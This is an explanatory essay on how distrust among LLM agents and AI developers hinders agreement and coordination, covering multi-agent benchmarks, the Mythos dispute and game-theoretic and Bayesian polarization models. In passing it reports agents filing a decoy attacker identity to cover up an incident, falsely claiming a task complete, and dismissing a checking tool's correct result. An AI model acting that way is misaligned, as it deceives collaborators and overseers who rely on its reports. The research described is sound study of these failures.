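# How distrust among AI agents and AI developers undermines coordination and agreement on facts

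## What distrust is and what parties need in order to act together

One party distrusts another when it doubts the other's honesty or competence and therefore gives the other's report less weight than it would give the same evidence gathered firsthand. Distrust has become a practical problem both among AI agents and among the companies that develop AI. Software agents that run on language models now divide work among themselves, and each depends on messages about work it cannot see. The companies that train the most advanced models (developers, or labs) make claims about their systems that rivals and governments can seldom check. Groups of agents or developers sometimes fail to agree on the facts, or agree on them but still fail to act. Distrust is one possible explanation, but conflicting interests, weak skills and misplaced trust can produce much the same result.

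An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, set up to carry out a task by taking actions and exchanging messages. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of such agents programming jobs. Each agent added its own feature to a private copy of the same program, and the researchers then merged the two copies. The agents could write to each other but could not open each other's files. Suppose agent A writes, in the paper's example, "I added the handler at line 50." Agent B can't check this, so it must decide whether to rely on the message. If B relies on it and the handler is missing, the merged program may fail. If B ignores it and the handler is there, B may overwrite the handler or write a second one.

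In April 2026, the developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release, saying it was too good at finding security flaws in software. Sam Altman, head of the rival developer OpenAI, called this fear-based marketing. He compared Anthropic to a firm that builds a bomb and then offers to sell people a shelter, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. In the same interview he granted that some safety concerns are legitimate and that very dangerous models are coming, so he seems to have mainly doubted Anthropic's reasons for speaking. By the end of the month OpenAI was limiting access to its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a reversal that La Opinión's *OpenAI hace lo mismo que criticó* (2026) described as ironic.

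David Sacks, an investor who co-leads a council that advises President Trump, took the same warning as close to a confession. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Washington, he "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon," according to Sacks, quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

Some evidence came from outside both companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporation. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, and that no model before Mythos had completed it. Ten runs are too few to rank the two models, but the results suggest that Anthropic's warning had substance, whatever its motives.

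### Honesty, competence and promises

A listener who doubts a speaker's honesty asks whether the speaker believes its own report. The listener's doubt is about private facts, namely what the speaker saw, what it knows and what it wants. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) created such a situation by having agents act for different people or organisations. In one group of scenarios, an agent had private instructions in a memo to cover up the source of a security incident. One agent received proof of the attacking machine's true identity but still filed a decoy identity.

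Doubt about competence is different, because a sincere speaker can be wrong. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of what agents lose by having to coordinate, describes two agents that each saw part of a street map. One listed walls from its part with the row and column numbers swapped, so six walls were in the wrong place. A little distrust would have helped, because its partner corrected some coordinates but never challenged the list, and the false walls shaped the route they agreed on.

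Agents can also distrust the wrong source. In *PARLEY* (2026), a test in which agents with different information solve puzzles together, a checking tool reported that one difference remained between two agents' grids. The agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the reported difference on an error in the tool.

A promise concerns something the speaker has not done yet. Honest and able parties can still break one, for instance because the deal no longer benefits them. One of the agents that Khatua and colleagues studied promised to add a check at lines 100–104 of a file and later reported the job complete with a checkmark, but the merged code did not contain the check. The report was a false claim about the present, yet the partner could not verify it any better than the original promise.

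Distrust, as defined above, consists of doubts about another party's honesty and competence. Writers on cooperation often use "trust" to mean an expectation about how another party will act. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats it as the probability that one company assigns to another's cooperating. A company can have one kind of trust without the other. OpenAI could believe a rival's entire safety report and still expect that rival to break a joint pledge, or dismiss the report as advertising and still expect the rival to keep the pledge.

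It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent is mistaken or lying. Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents stating in their final reports that documents were "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked it. An observer cannot distinguish that mistake from a lie without logs of what each agent did. Computer scientists who design agreement protocols mostly avoid this problem by treating malfunction and malice alike. They call an agent Byzantine if it may lie or behave arbitrarily while appearing normal. A protocol can withstand only a limited share of Byzantine agents.

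### Knowing what the others know

Suppose two labs each privately conclude that an upcoming type of model is too dangerous to release, and each would hold back if the other did. To hold back, lab A must both believe the models are dangerous and expect lab B to hold back. Whether B will do so depends on whether it accepts the danger and whether it expects A to hold back, which in turn depends on what B thinks A believes. The two labs can therefore both release such models even though they agree about the danger.

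Common knowledge would remove the difficulty. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Telling both labs something in the same room comes close to creating common knowledge, but telling each lab the same thing privately does not, because neither learns what the other heard. Askell and colleagues say that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, and that mistakenly believing others lack the concern can damage cooperation. By that reasoning, the quarrel over Mythos may have done harm even if the two companies held similar views of the risk, since each company's public words were poor evidence of what it privately believed.

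In practice, parties don't need an endless chain of knowing what the others know. A weaker standard is shared factual grounding, a set of facts that all parties accept, and know the others accept, well enough to act on. Some of the successful pairs of agents in *CooperBench* reached it by explicitly confirming with each other who would do which part before starting, whereas a one-sided declaration might have gone unread. Such mutual confirmation was rare.

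The term "grounding" comes from research on conversation, particularly Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 work. It is the process by which people in a conversation try to make sure they understand what is said in the same way. One person says something, the other shows how they understood it, and they continue once both accept that understanding. People do this constantly, with nods and half-repeated phrases, and hardly notice.

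*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the process failed between two copies of the model grok-3. Each copy received a map of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, so they needed to combine their maps to see the whole maze. The first agent gave positions as row, then column, without stating its convention, and the second read them as column, then row. The start (1,1) and goal (5,5) read the same under both conventions, so nothing alerted the agents to the mismatch. Referring to a square hidden on its map, the second agent said, "I'll trust your information," and proposed moving down to (2,1). The first agent agreed. But the square below the start was a wall, which was visible on the second agent's own map.

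Neither agent was suspicious or had any reason to deceive, and more trust would have changed nothing. The first agent had also misreported a hidden square as open, so the failure was one of competence as well as grounding. *PARLEY* counts the two separately, with grounding failures at 17.4%. It classes unclear or redundant communication as a grounding failure, and errors in tracking the state of the task as verification failures.

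### Cheap talk, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call messages cheap talk when they take no money or effort to send and bind nobody. Such messages can still inform when speaker and listener want the same result, as the agents in *CooperBench* did, because the speaker has no reason to mislead. They become unreliable when the speaker would send the same message whether or not it was true. Altman's complaint is essentially that a company with protection to sell would call its model dangerous even if it wasn't. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the same issue in September, when it asked what the two companies had to gain by warning about their own systems.

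Withholding a product costs Anthropic money, which is some evidence that its warning was sincere. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a restricted release can also make a product more desirable. A costly act is good evidence of sincerity only if it would have cost a bluffing company even more.

Whether talk is enough also depends on what the parties stand to gain. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing. Both prefer a share of the stag to a hare, so neither gains by deserting a partner who is certain to turn up. Only doubt can keep them from hunting the stag together, and how much doubt that takes depends on the payoffs. A hunter may desert even a reliable partner because he suspects that the partner doubts him.

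The prisoner's dilemma looks similar, but even full trust does not produce cooperation in it. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a shorter sentence for testifying against the other. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, yet if both testify, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. A suspect who is certain that the other will keep quiet still gets a shorter sentence by testifying.

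The remedy for distrust among developers depends on this distinction. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe a possible "race to the bottom" in which each company cuts safety work to keep its place, and all of them end up with riskier systems and roughly the same ranking. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four concern payoffs: a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller prize for exploiting a cooperator, and a heavier loss when everybody defects. They note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Believable information about one another might be enough if the labs are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for example through liability law or regulation.

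It is not obvious which game the labs are playing, and the answer may change over time. Repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because a lab that cheats risks later retaliation. Askell and colleagues also concede that their pessimistic scenario assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which AI development may not offer. Trust and payoffs affect each other. A lab that expects cooperation will value it more, and rivals who see this have more reason to trust that lab.

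### What each kind of evidence can establish

A formal model's assumptions deserve as much attention as its result, because the result follows from them. Askell and colleagues openly state that their analysis assumes companies either cooperate or defect, with nothing in between, and that each perfectly understands what the other does and says. The second assumption leaves the problem of grounding out of the analysis.

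Experiments can isolate the causes of failed collaboration. Davidson and colleagues gave a single model both halves of a maze map, then gave one half each to two copies of the same model. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse in pairs, so the loss came from having to collaborate rather than from an inability to solve mazes. The comparison doesn't show which part of collaborating went wrong. Khatua and colleagues tested the role of communication by comparing coding agents with and without a messaging tool. Messaging reduced clashes between the two sets of edits but made no statistically significant difference to whether the finished program worked.

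Logs and case records capture many causes acting at once, so it is easy to read too much into them. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. Broken commitments accounted for 32% and poor communication for 26%. The researchers suggest that a "trust paradox" is at work, in which training teaches models to demand evidence and resist claims they cannot check. This is sensible when dealing with strangers, but it undermines cooperation with a teammate whose files they cannot open. If this explanation is right, distrust caused the largest group of failures.

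This is a hypothesis, and agents that simply failed to use the message would produce the same results. In more than 2,500 recorded runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, which is hard to reconcile with an instinct to verify. But the two studies used different tasks and models, and Shekkizhar and colleagues say they can establish from their logs which failures occur, not how often. Separating suspicion from inattention would require an experiment that varies only the suspicion.

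Researchers can do that with agents but not with the Mythos dispute, where OpenAI had a commercial reason to belittle the warning whether or not the company believed it.

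## Models of belief: how doubting a rival's evidence widens a disagreement

In the simplest formal models of distrust, the parties only want to know whether some claim is true, and money and rivalry play no part. The puzzle is why they still don't end up agreeing.

Disagreement is puzzling because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under ideal conditions, two people cannot agree to disagree. Suppose Ian and Jill start with the same prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to everything that might be the case, including what each of them might observe. Each then sees some private evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If their credences in a claim (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) then become common knowledge, they must be equal, even if neither has shown the other any evidence.

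To prove this, let C stand for everything that is common knowledge between Ian and Jill, and suppose Jill's credence is 0.7. C is compatible with several things Jill might have observed, and her credence would have to be 0.7 after any of them, because otherwise her credence would not be common knowledge. Someone who started from the shared prior and learned only C would average over these possibilities and also arrive at 0.7. By the same argument, that person would arrive at Ian's credence, so Ian's credence is 0.7 too.

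Ian's credence is evidence about what Ian has seen, so Jill should take it into account. If two labs know each other's credence that a model is dangerous and still disagree, one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. The models below differ in which condition fails.

### Two actions and a rule for doubtful evidence

The philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) begin *Scientific Polarization* with a dispute among doctors over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Some doctors believe it can and prescribe long courses, but most reject this view. Both camps seem to want to help patients and can read the same studies, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry.

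In the model, a group of agents repeatedly chooses between two actions, such as two treatments. The agents all know that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, but the agents know only that its success rate is either slightly higher or slightly lower than A's. Each agent starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, agents who favour B try it a fixed number of times, and the others take A. All the agents then see all the results. They learn nothing from trials of A, because they already know its success rate, so an agent who avoids B can learn about it only from those who try it.

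When the agents take each other's results at face value, the group always reaches a consensus, usually the correct one. Sometimes an unlucky run of results leads everyone to reject B, and then nobody tests it again. The agents start with different credences, so they lack the common prior that Aumann's theorem assumes, but this alone does not prevent consensus.

To add distrust, O'Connor and Weatherall use a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence. Let H be the claim that B is better and E the result that Ian reports to Jill. Jill's new credence in H is

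Pf(H) = Pi(H | E) · Pf(E) + Pi(H | not E) · Pf(not E)

Here Pi stands for Jill's probabilities before Ian's report, and Pf for her probabilities after it. Pi(H | E) is the credence she would have in H if she were certain of the result, and Pi(H | not E) is the credence she would have in H if she were certain the result had not occurred. Pf(E) is her credence, after hearing Ian, that the result is real, and Pf(not E) is 1 − Pf(E). If she believes him completely, Pf(E) is 1 and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

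Jeffrey's rule does not settle how far Jill should believe Ian. O'Connor and Weatherall make this depend on how much the two already disagree:

Pf(E) = 1 − min(1, d·m) · (1 − Pi(E))

The distance d is the absolute difference between their credences in H. The mistrust multiplier m sets how quickly doubt grows with that distance. Pi(E) is the probability Jill gave to the result before she heard of it, and min(1, d·m) is the smaller of 1 and d times m. If d is 0, Jill believes the report fully. Once d·m reaches 1, Pf(E) equals Pi(E), so the report doesn't change her beliefs. With m = 2, this happens once their credences are 0.5 apart.

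Jill follows this rule because she can't observe how reliable Ian is. She judges him by whether he has been right before, and her best guide to that is her own beliefs. If he has reached a very different conclusion, she supposes that he is less reliable.

Substituting the second formula into the first gives something much easier to use. Write k for min(1, d·m). Then

Pf(H) = (1 − k) · Pi(H | E) + k · Pi(H)

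Jill moves a fraction 1 − k of the way that a fully trusting listener would move.

### One round, worked through

Suppose B's success rate is either 0.6 or 0.4. Ian's credence that B is better is 0.6 and Jill's is 0.3. Ian tries B ten times and succeeds seven times. That result is (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5.06, times as likely if B is the better action. Ian multiplies his odds by this factor, and his credence rises to 0.88. If Jill trusted him fully, her credence would rise to 0.68. But their initial credences are 0.3 apart, so with m = 2 she moves only 40% of the way, to 0.45. O'Connor and Weatherall report these figures without stating m, but a value of 2 reproduces them.

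Both agents have moved towards the truth, and yet the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43. Other values of m give different results from the same ten trials:

| Mistrust multiplier m | How far Jill moves, compared with full trust | Jill's new credence | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The size of the gap matters less than whether Jill's belief crosses 0.5. At m = 1 the gap also grows slightly, but Jill now favours B, so she will try it herself, and she trusts her own results completely. At m = 2 she stays with A and still depends on Ian, whom she now trusts less. If he gets seven successes again, she moves only 14% of the way, which takes her just past 0.50. She then starts testing B, so the two may well agree eventually.

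If Jill had started at 0.2, the first report would have taken her to 0.27, while Ian went to 0.88. They would then have been 0.61 apart, so she would have ignored his later reports, and further successes would only have moved him further from her. If she had trusted him fully, the same ten trials would have taken her to 0.56, and she would have begun trying B.

### How often groups split

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents. They varied B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.8, the number of trials per round from 1 to 100, and m from 0 to 3, with 1,000 runs for each combination. Across all combinations, 50% of runs ended in stable polarization, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the false answer. Every agent saw every result, so lack of access to information cannot explain the polarization.

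The 50% figure is an average over the settings the researchers chose to try, and they warn against taking it too seriously. They also counted a run as polarized if even one agent kept disagreeing with the rest, which partly explains why larger groups polarized slightly more often.

At m = 1, no stable split occurs, because two credences always differ by less than 1 and every report therefore counts for something. Distrust still slows agreement, which took two to three times as long on average in the groups of six that O'Connor and Weatherall timed. Just above m = 1, a split becomes possible, but only for extreme sceptics. At m = 1.1, for example, an agent with a credence of 0.04 ignores one with a credence of 0.99. At higher values of m, splits become common. A larger advantage for B makes them rarer, but when distrust is strong enough, nearly every group splits, however good B is.

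More distrust also leaves more agents with the false belief. Agents who are wrong about B do not test it, so they depend on evidence from agents who do, but they have stopped believing those agents.

O'Connor and Weatherall got similar results with several other discounting formulas, provided that a report has no positive effect at all once the two agents' beliefs are far enough apart. If influence shrinks with distance but never vanishes, the group eventually agrees, though this can take so long that the split is stable for practical purposes. Agreement that would take a thousand more exchanges hardly helps a developer that has to decide about a release next month.

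In a harsher version of the model, doubt can do more than cancel a report. The formula becomes

Pf(E) = max(1 − d·m·(1 − Pi(E)), 0)

When d·m exceeds 1, Ian's report makes Jill think the result less likely than she did before, which O'Connor and Weatherall call anti-updating. If the Jill who had reached 0.27, and is 0.61 away from Ian, hears of another seven successes in ten, she concludes that this did not happen, and her credence drops to 0.23. Sceptics fall below 0.01 with anti-updating, whereas in the milder version they settle at various credences below 0.5. Splits become slightly more common and more agents end up wrong, because reports from confident believers in B lower the credence of moderates whom other moderates might have persuaded.

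The two versions describe different reactions to a warning. A rival who dismisses Anthropic's statements about Mythos as marketing, and thinks the model is as dangerous as before, is ignoring a report. An anti-updater would think Mythos less dangerous than before because Anthropic had called it dangerous.

### From one question to the next

Rivals seldom disagree about only one thing. Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extended the model to agents who face two unrelated choices of the same kind and judge each other by their beliefs on both. The distance d becomes the straight-line distance between two points on a square, whose sides are the credences on the two questions:

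d = √[(difference on question 1)² + (difference on question 2)²]

This distance can be as large as 1.41, so a smaller multiplier is enough to cut agents off from each other. The agents are certain to agree on everything eventually only if m is at most about 0.71.

In one set of simulations, half the agents began certain of the truth on question 1 and half certain of the opposite, while their credences on question 2 were random. Agents in opposite camps were therefore always at least 1 apart. At m = 1, which produced no lasting splits when there was a single question, agents ignored the other camp's evidence on question 2, even from agents who shared their view of it. As distrust rose, the groups increasingly split over question 2 as well, and the new split matched the old one more closely than chance would predict. Which camp ended up right about question 2 was a matter of luck. Above m =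 1 the match weakened, because the agents broke into four camps, one for each combination of beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor also found such factions when agents formed both beliefs at the same time.

The belief on question 1 stays fixed whatever the evidence, so it could equally represent membership of a party or a company. The results don't depend on any connection between the two questions, so two developers who disagree about how soon AI will do most jobs could come to ignore each other's tests of whether a model deceives its users.

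In one result, however, raising m from 0 to 0.71 slightly increased the share of true beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor think this is because slower learning makes a group less likely to settle early on a wrong answer.

### Shared data that means different things

Two people can also fail to agree when they watch the same data arrive and neither has to rely on the other's word. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) models people who update by Bayes' rule but start with different priors. According to standard results, even people who start far apart will converge as signals accumulate, provided they know how reliable the signals are and neither has ruled out the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues asked what happens if people are very slightly unsure of that reliability.

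Suppose a lab runs a safety test on one model many times. Jill is almost sure that the test comes out positive 70% of the time if the model is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is safe. Ian is almost sure that the figures are 75% and 25%. Each also thinks there is a tiny chance that the result is unrelated to whether the model is dangerous. Jill starts out assigning a probability of 1/3 to the model being dangerous, and Ian 2/3.

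After a huge number of runs, 75% are positive. Ian concludes that the model is dangerous. Jill expected either 70% or 30%, and with so many runs, chance can't explain the difference. She concludes that the test doesn't work and goes back to a 1/3 probability of danger. The gap between them has doubled from 1/3 to 2/3, even though both can see the same unlimited data. If 70% of runs had been positive, Jill would have become nearly certain of danger and Ian would have stayed at 2/3. No frequency of positive results brings the gap below 1/3. Yet before the testing starts, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

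Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which most people would react the same way as Jill. If inspectors find nuclear residue at three sites in a country, this is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere they look, faulty instruments are the more likely explanation.

Only some kinds of uncertainty prevent agreement. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model, some vanishingly small uncertainty prevents it, but whether a particular kind does so depends on how people treat surprises. In their main example, agreement survives if the probability a person gives to unexpected frequencies falls off very fast, as in the bell curve, but not if it falls off slowly, as in the distributions that economists use for large fortunes. They also show that the two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before they separate, so labs with a few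 hundred test results may never see their beliefs separate.

An earlier version of the work, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), mentions the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. People who believed it did presumably saw the inspectors' contrary findings as biased. Here the model comes close to describing distrust, because people may be unsure what a signal means if they think somebody is trying to manipulate it. In the example above, however, neither Ian nor Jill doubts anyone's honesty, although an observer who saw Jill dismiss data that Ian found conclusive could easily assume that she suspected dishonesty.

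More data would not help these two until they agree on what it would mean. Agreeing on how the test should behave is not always enough, and they must also agree on what to conclude if it behaves in a way neither expected.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, the economists Hsiaw and Cheng (2016) assume that people share a common prior but misapply Bayes' rule. People who hear from an unfamiliar expert should update their beliefs about the claim and the expert's reliability at the same time. Instead, they do what Hsiaw and Cheng call pre-screening: they first use the expert's statements to judge the expert, then use the same statements again, weighted by that judgement, to judge the claim.

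A simplified calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a good expert is right 80% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time, an expert is equally likely to be either, and Jill's credence in the claim starts at 0.5. An expert makes three statements, all in favour of the claim. Jill reasons that three matching statements are more likely from a good expert, so her credence that this one is good rises from 0.5 to 0.68. She then applies the new figure to the same three statements, and her credence in the claim rises to 0.89 instead of the correct 0.83.

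A second expert now makes three statements against the claim. Jill already believes the claim, so she rates this expert at 0.33, weights the statements accordingly, and ends at 0.74. Ian hears the same two experts in the opposite order and ends at 0.26. Jill and Ian had the same prior, heard the same six statements and made the same error. Bayes' rule would have returned both of them to 0.5.

It is reasonable to judge an expert by whether he agrees with what one already has reason to believe, and a careful Bayesian does so too. But after hearing the second expert, the Bayesian would also think less of the first and end up trusting the two equally, whereas pre-screening lets first impressions last. Hsiaw and Cheng point out that pre-screening also explains why people who disagree about the facts so often disagree about who is credible, a pattern they see in arguments over economics, climate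 change and medicine. The same could happen among AI companies, where whoever first explains a new risk to an official may have an advantage over whoever explains it second.

### Whether discounting is a mistake

The discounting rule in O'Connor and Weatherall's model is an assumption. They call the formulas arbitrary and claim only that following them is reasonable for an individual, not that it is rational. So the model shows what would happen if people discounted evidence this way, but not whether they do.

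There is a good case that some discounting is rational. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) describes a Bayesian who is unsure whether information comes from its stated source. She gives weight τ (tau) to the official account of how likely each report is, and 1 − τ to some other account. Suppose that, officially, a report has a 50% chance of appearing if a claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, which makes it five-to-one evidence for the claim. Suppose also that an unreliable source would produce the report 30% of the time either way. If τ is one half, the chances become 40% and 20%, and the report is only two-to-one evidence.

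If the report is ten times rarer on the official account, 5% against 1%, and nothing else changes, the official ratio is still five to one, but the mixed chances are 17.5% and 15.5%, so the report is almost no evidence. Noor and Yang compare this to an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so unlikely that the reader suspects a scam. They also cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they were not fully confident in the description of their information. Discounting can therefore be reasonable, but O'Connor and Weatherall's rule doesn't follow, because τ need not fall as the listener disagrees more with the source.

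A more serious limitation is that every agent in the main model is honest and equally competent, so discounting can do little except throw away good evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge this and give the example of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which tobacco companies founded in 1954, supposedly to study the health effects of smoking, and used to spread misleading results. They also discuss a model by Holman and Bruner (2015) in which one agent always produces skewed results, and the group does much better if its members can learn to give that agent less weight. Dishonest speakers may also adapt to their listeners. Cheng and Hsiaw's *Bayesian Doublespeak* (2023) shows that a deceptive speaker can keep listeners divided even after infinitely many messages.

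Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, planted one false statement in a simulated mining settlement. Agents set to trust its source wasted about 900 actions per run on it, while agents set to distrust the source wasted none. Because the statement was false, the comparison measures the effort that distrust can save, but not what agents lose by distrusting a true report.

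A group that includes liars needs some basis for discounting evidence. Holman and Bruner's agents judge a source by whether its evidence is surprising rather than by what it believes. This is an improvement, but it can still split a group, because agents whom the liar has already influenced find the liar's later results plausible. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most other people's. This would identify a biased lab without penalising an honest one for holding unusual opinions. However, it requires many independent sources testing the same thing, and only a handful of companies can test the most advanced AI models before release.

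### Do language models discount like this?

No one appears to have published a repeat of O'Connor and Weatherall's network simulation that replaces its simple agents with LLM agents. The closest studies test the model's components separately.

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, responds to other people's claims. They gave it invented records bearing on a question, such as which of two canal locks opened first. An analyst with a known track record, such as 16 right out of 20 earlier questions, then stated an answer. The researchers measured the statement's effect by comparing how many more records it took to reverse the model's answer with and without the analyst. In 94.7% of 550 measurements, the model moved in the direction their theory predicts. The theory predicts that a listener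 moves away from the claims of someone who is usually wrong. This anti-updating makes sense here because, if someone gets 16 out of 20 two-answer questions wrong, the opposite of what they say is probably right.

Their other experiment comes closer to the assumption that O'Connor and Weatherall had to make. The model received an opinion it had expressed earlier, on a topic such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. It then read statements by another agent and estimated the chance that this agent's judgement was sound. The prompt did not indicate how reliable the agent was. The theory predicts that agreement raises the estimate and disagreement lowers it, and 86% of 712 measured changes went the predicted way. At least one language model therefore judges a source by whether the source shares its views. The topics were matters of opinion, so the result might differ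 for questions with checkable answers.

Caticha and colleagues then simulated populations of up to 400 agents that follow the same theory. Starting from random opinions and levels of trust, the agents separated into two camps that trusted their own members and distrusted the other side. When the researchers made all agents perceive more agreement than there was, the population reached a consensus instead. The agents were small mathematical learners, not LLMs, and they had no way to test their opinions against the world, so neither camp was right or wrong.

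Studies that do put LLM agents into networks have had different results. According to the literature review in *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), Chuang and colleagues (2024) found that such networks drift towards consensus unless the researchers induce confirmation bias, whereas Piao and colleagues (2025) observed polarization in networks that thousands of LLM agents formed themselves. Drifting into agreement would be a different problem from the one O'Connor and Weatherall describe, and distrust might even reduce it.

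Some recent models are also good at basing trust on a partner's record. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide when to rely on a fallible partner, when to check its work and when to help. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice at all three stages in 96.9% of them, and the weakest model in 56.5%. Some models reacted to the evidence but were too cautious throughout. In one scenario, the cheapest course was to keep a basic contract after a partner's success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed one after a failure. However, Chu and Huang told the models the rules governing each partner's performance, which an agent receiving a report from a rival company's agent would not know.

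## Models of action: when doubt stops a plan that everyone prefers

Labs that agree that a model is dangerous must still decide what to do about it. If one lab holds back while its rivals continue, it falls behind and most of the danger remains, so it needs some confidence that the others will hold back too. How much confidence it needs depends on the payoffs and the number of labs.

### How much trust a joint plan needs

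Suppose two labs can each delay a risky release. If both delay, each gets a payoff of 10. A lab that releases gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lab that delays alone gets 0. This is a stag hunt. If lab A believes lab B will delay with probability p, delaying is worth 10p to A on average and releasing is worth 3, so A should delay if p is above 0.30.

With more labs, suppose the plan works only if everybody joins. If A thinks that each of the n − 1 others will delay with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that they all delay is p multiplied by itself n − 1 times. A should delay if

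p^(n−1) > 0.3, which means p > 0.3^(1/(n−1))

The threshold is 0.67 with four labs and 0.87 with ten. A lab that considers each of its nine rivals 85% reliable could still be right to release, because the chance that all nine hold back is only 23%. An experiment in the next section gives language-model agents the same payoffs.

The threshold rises so steeply with the number of labs because of two assumptions. The first is that the labs decide independently. If they instead all respond to the same event, so that all of them delay or none does, a 0.30 chance of that event is enough for any number of labs. A public signal can therefore help even if it makes no single lab more reliable. The second assumption is that one defector ruins the plan. If the plan needs only nine of ten labs to take part, the threshold falls from 0.87 to about 0.75.

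In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Askell and colleagues wrote down the general version of this calculation for AI companies. Let a be a company's payoff when both cooperate, b its payoff when it cooperates alone, c its payoff when it defects against a cooperator, and d its payoff when both defect. Cooperating is rational if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

If a is larger than c and d is larger than b, this rearranges to

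p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]

The stag hunt above has a = 10, b = 0 and c = d = 3, which again gives 0.30. The five letters in the condition correspond to the five factors listed earlier. One is trust itself, p, and the other four lower the trust a company needs. The table shows the effect of improving each payoff in the example by two points.

| Factor | Change | Two labs | Four labs | Ten labs |
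|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Shared upside | Joint delay pays 12 instead of 10 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Low exposure | Delaying alone pays 2 instead of 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Low advantage | Releasing while the others delay pays 1 instead of 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Shared downside | Releasing when others also release pays 1 instead of 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

In this example, reducing the loss to a lab that holds back alone encourages restraint more than an equal bonus for success does. A lab near the 0.30 threshold thinks its partner probably won't hold back, so the payoff in that case matters more to its decision.

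If the payoff for releasing while the other lab delays is 9, the two-lab threshold rises to 0.75. If that payoff is more than 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a lab does better by releasing even if it fully trusts the other to delay.

Disagreement about the facts can also raise the threshold. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that takes a risk less seriously sees less harm in racing. A cautious rival that knows this has less reason to expect cooperation and more to fear if that company gets ahead. The polarized groups in the last section would therefore find it hard to act together even if every member were honest and kept its promises.

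### Defensive steps that look hostile

A lab's estimate of p changes as it watches its rivals. Askell and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which one company visibly loses trust in a second, which gives the second a reason to lose trust in the first. Trust can also grow this way, when one company's show of trust leads the other to trust it more.

The political scientist Robert Jervis had described such spirals between states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). A state that only wants to be safe buys weapons. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the motive, so it buys weapons as well, and the first state takes this as confirmation of its fears. Jervis thought leaders made the spiral worse by assuming that everyone else knew their intentions were peaceful. When a neighbour armed, they didn't consider that it might be afraid of them, and concluded that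 it must be hostile.

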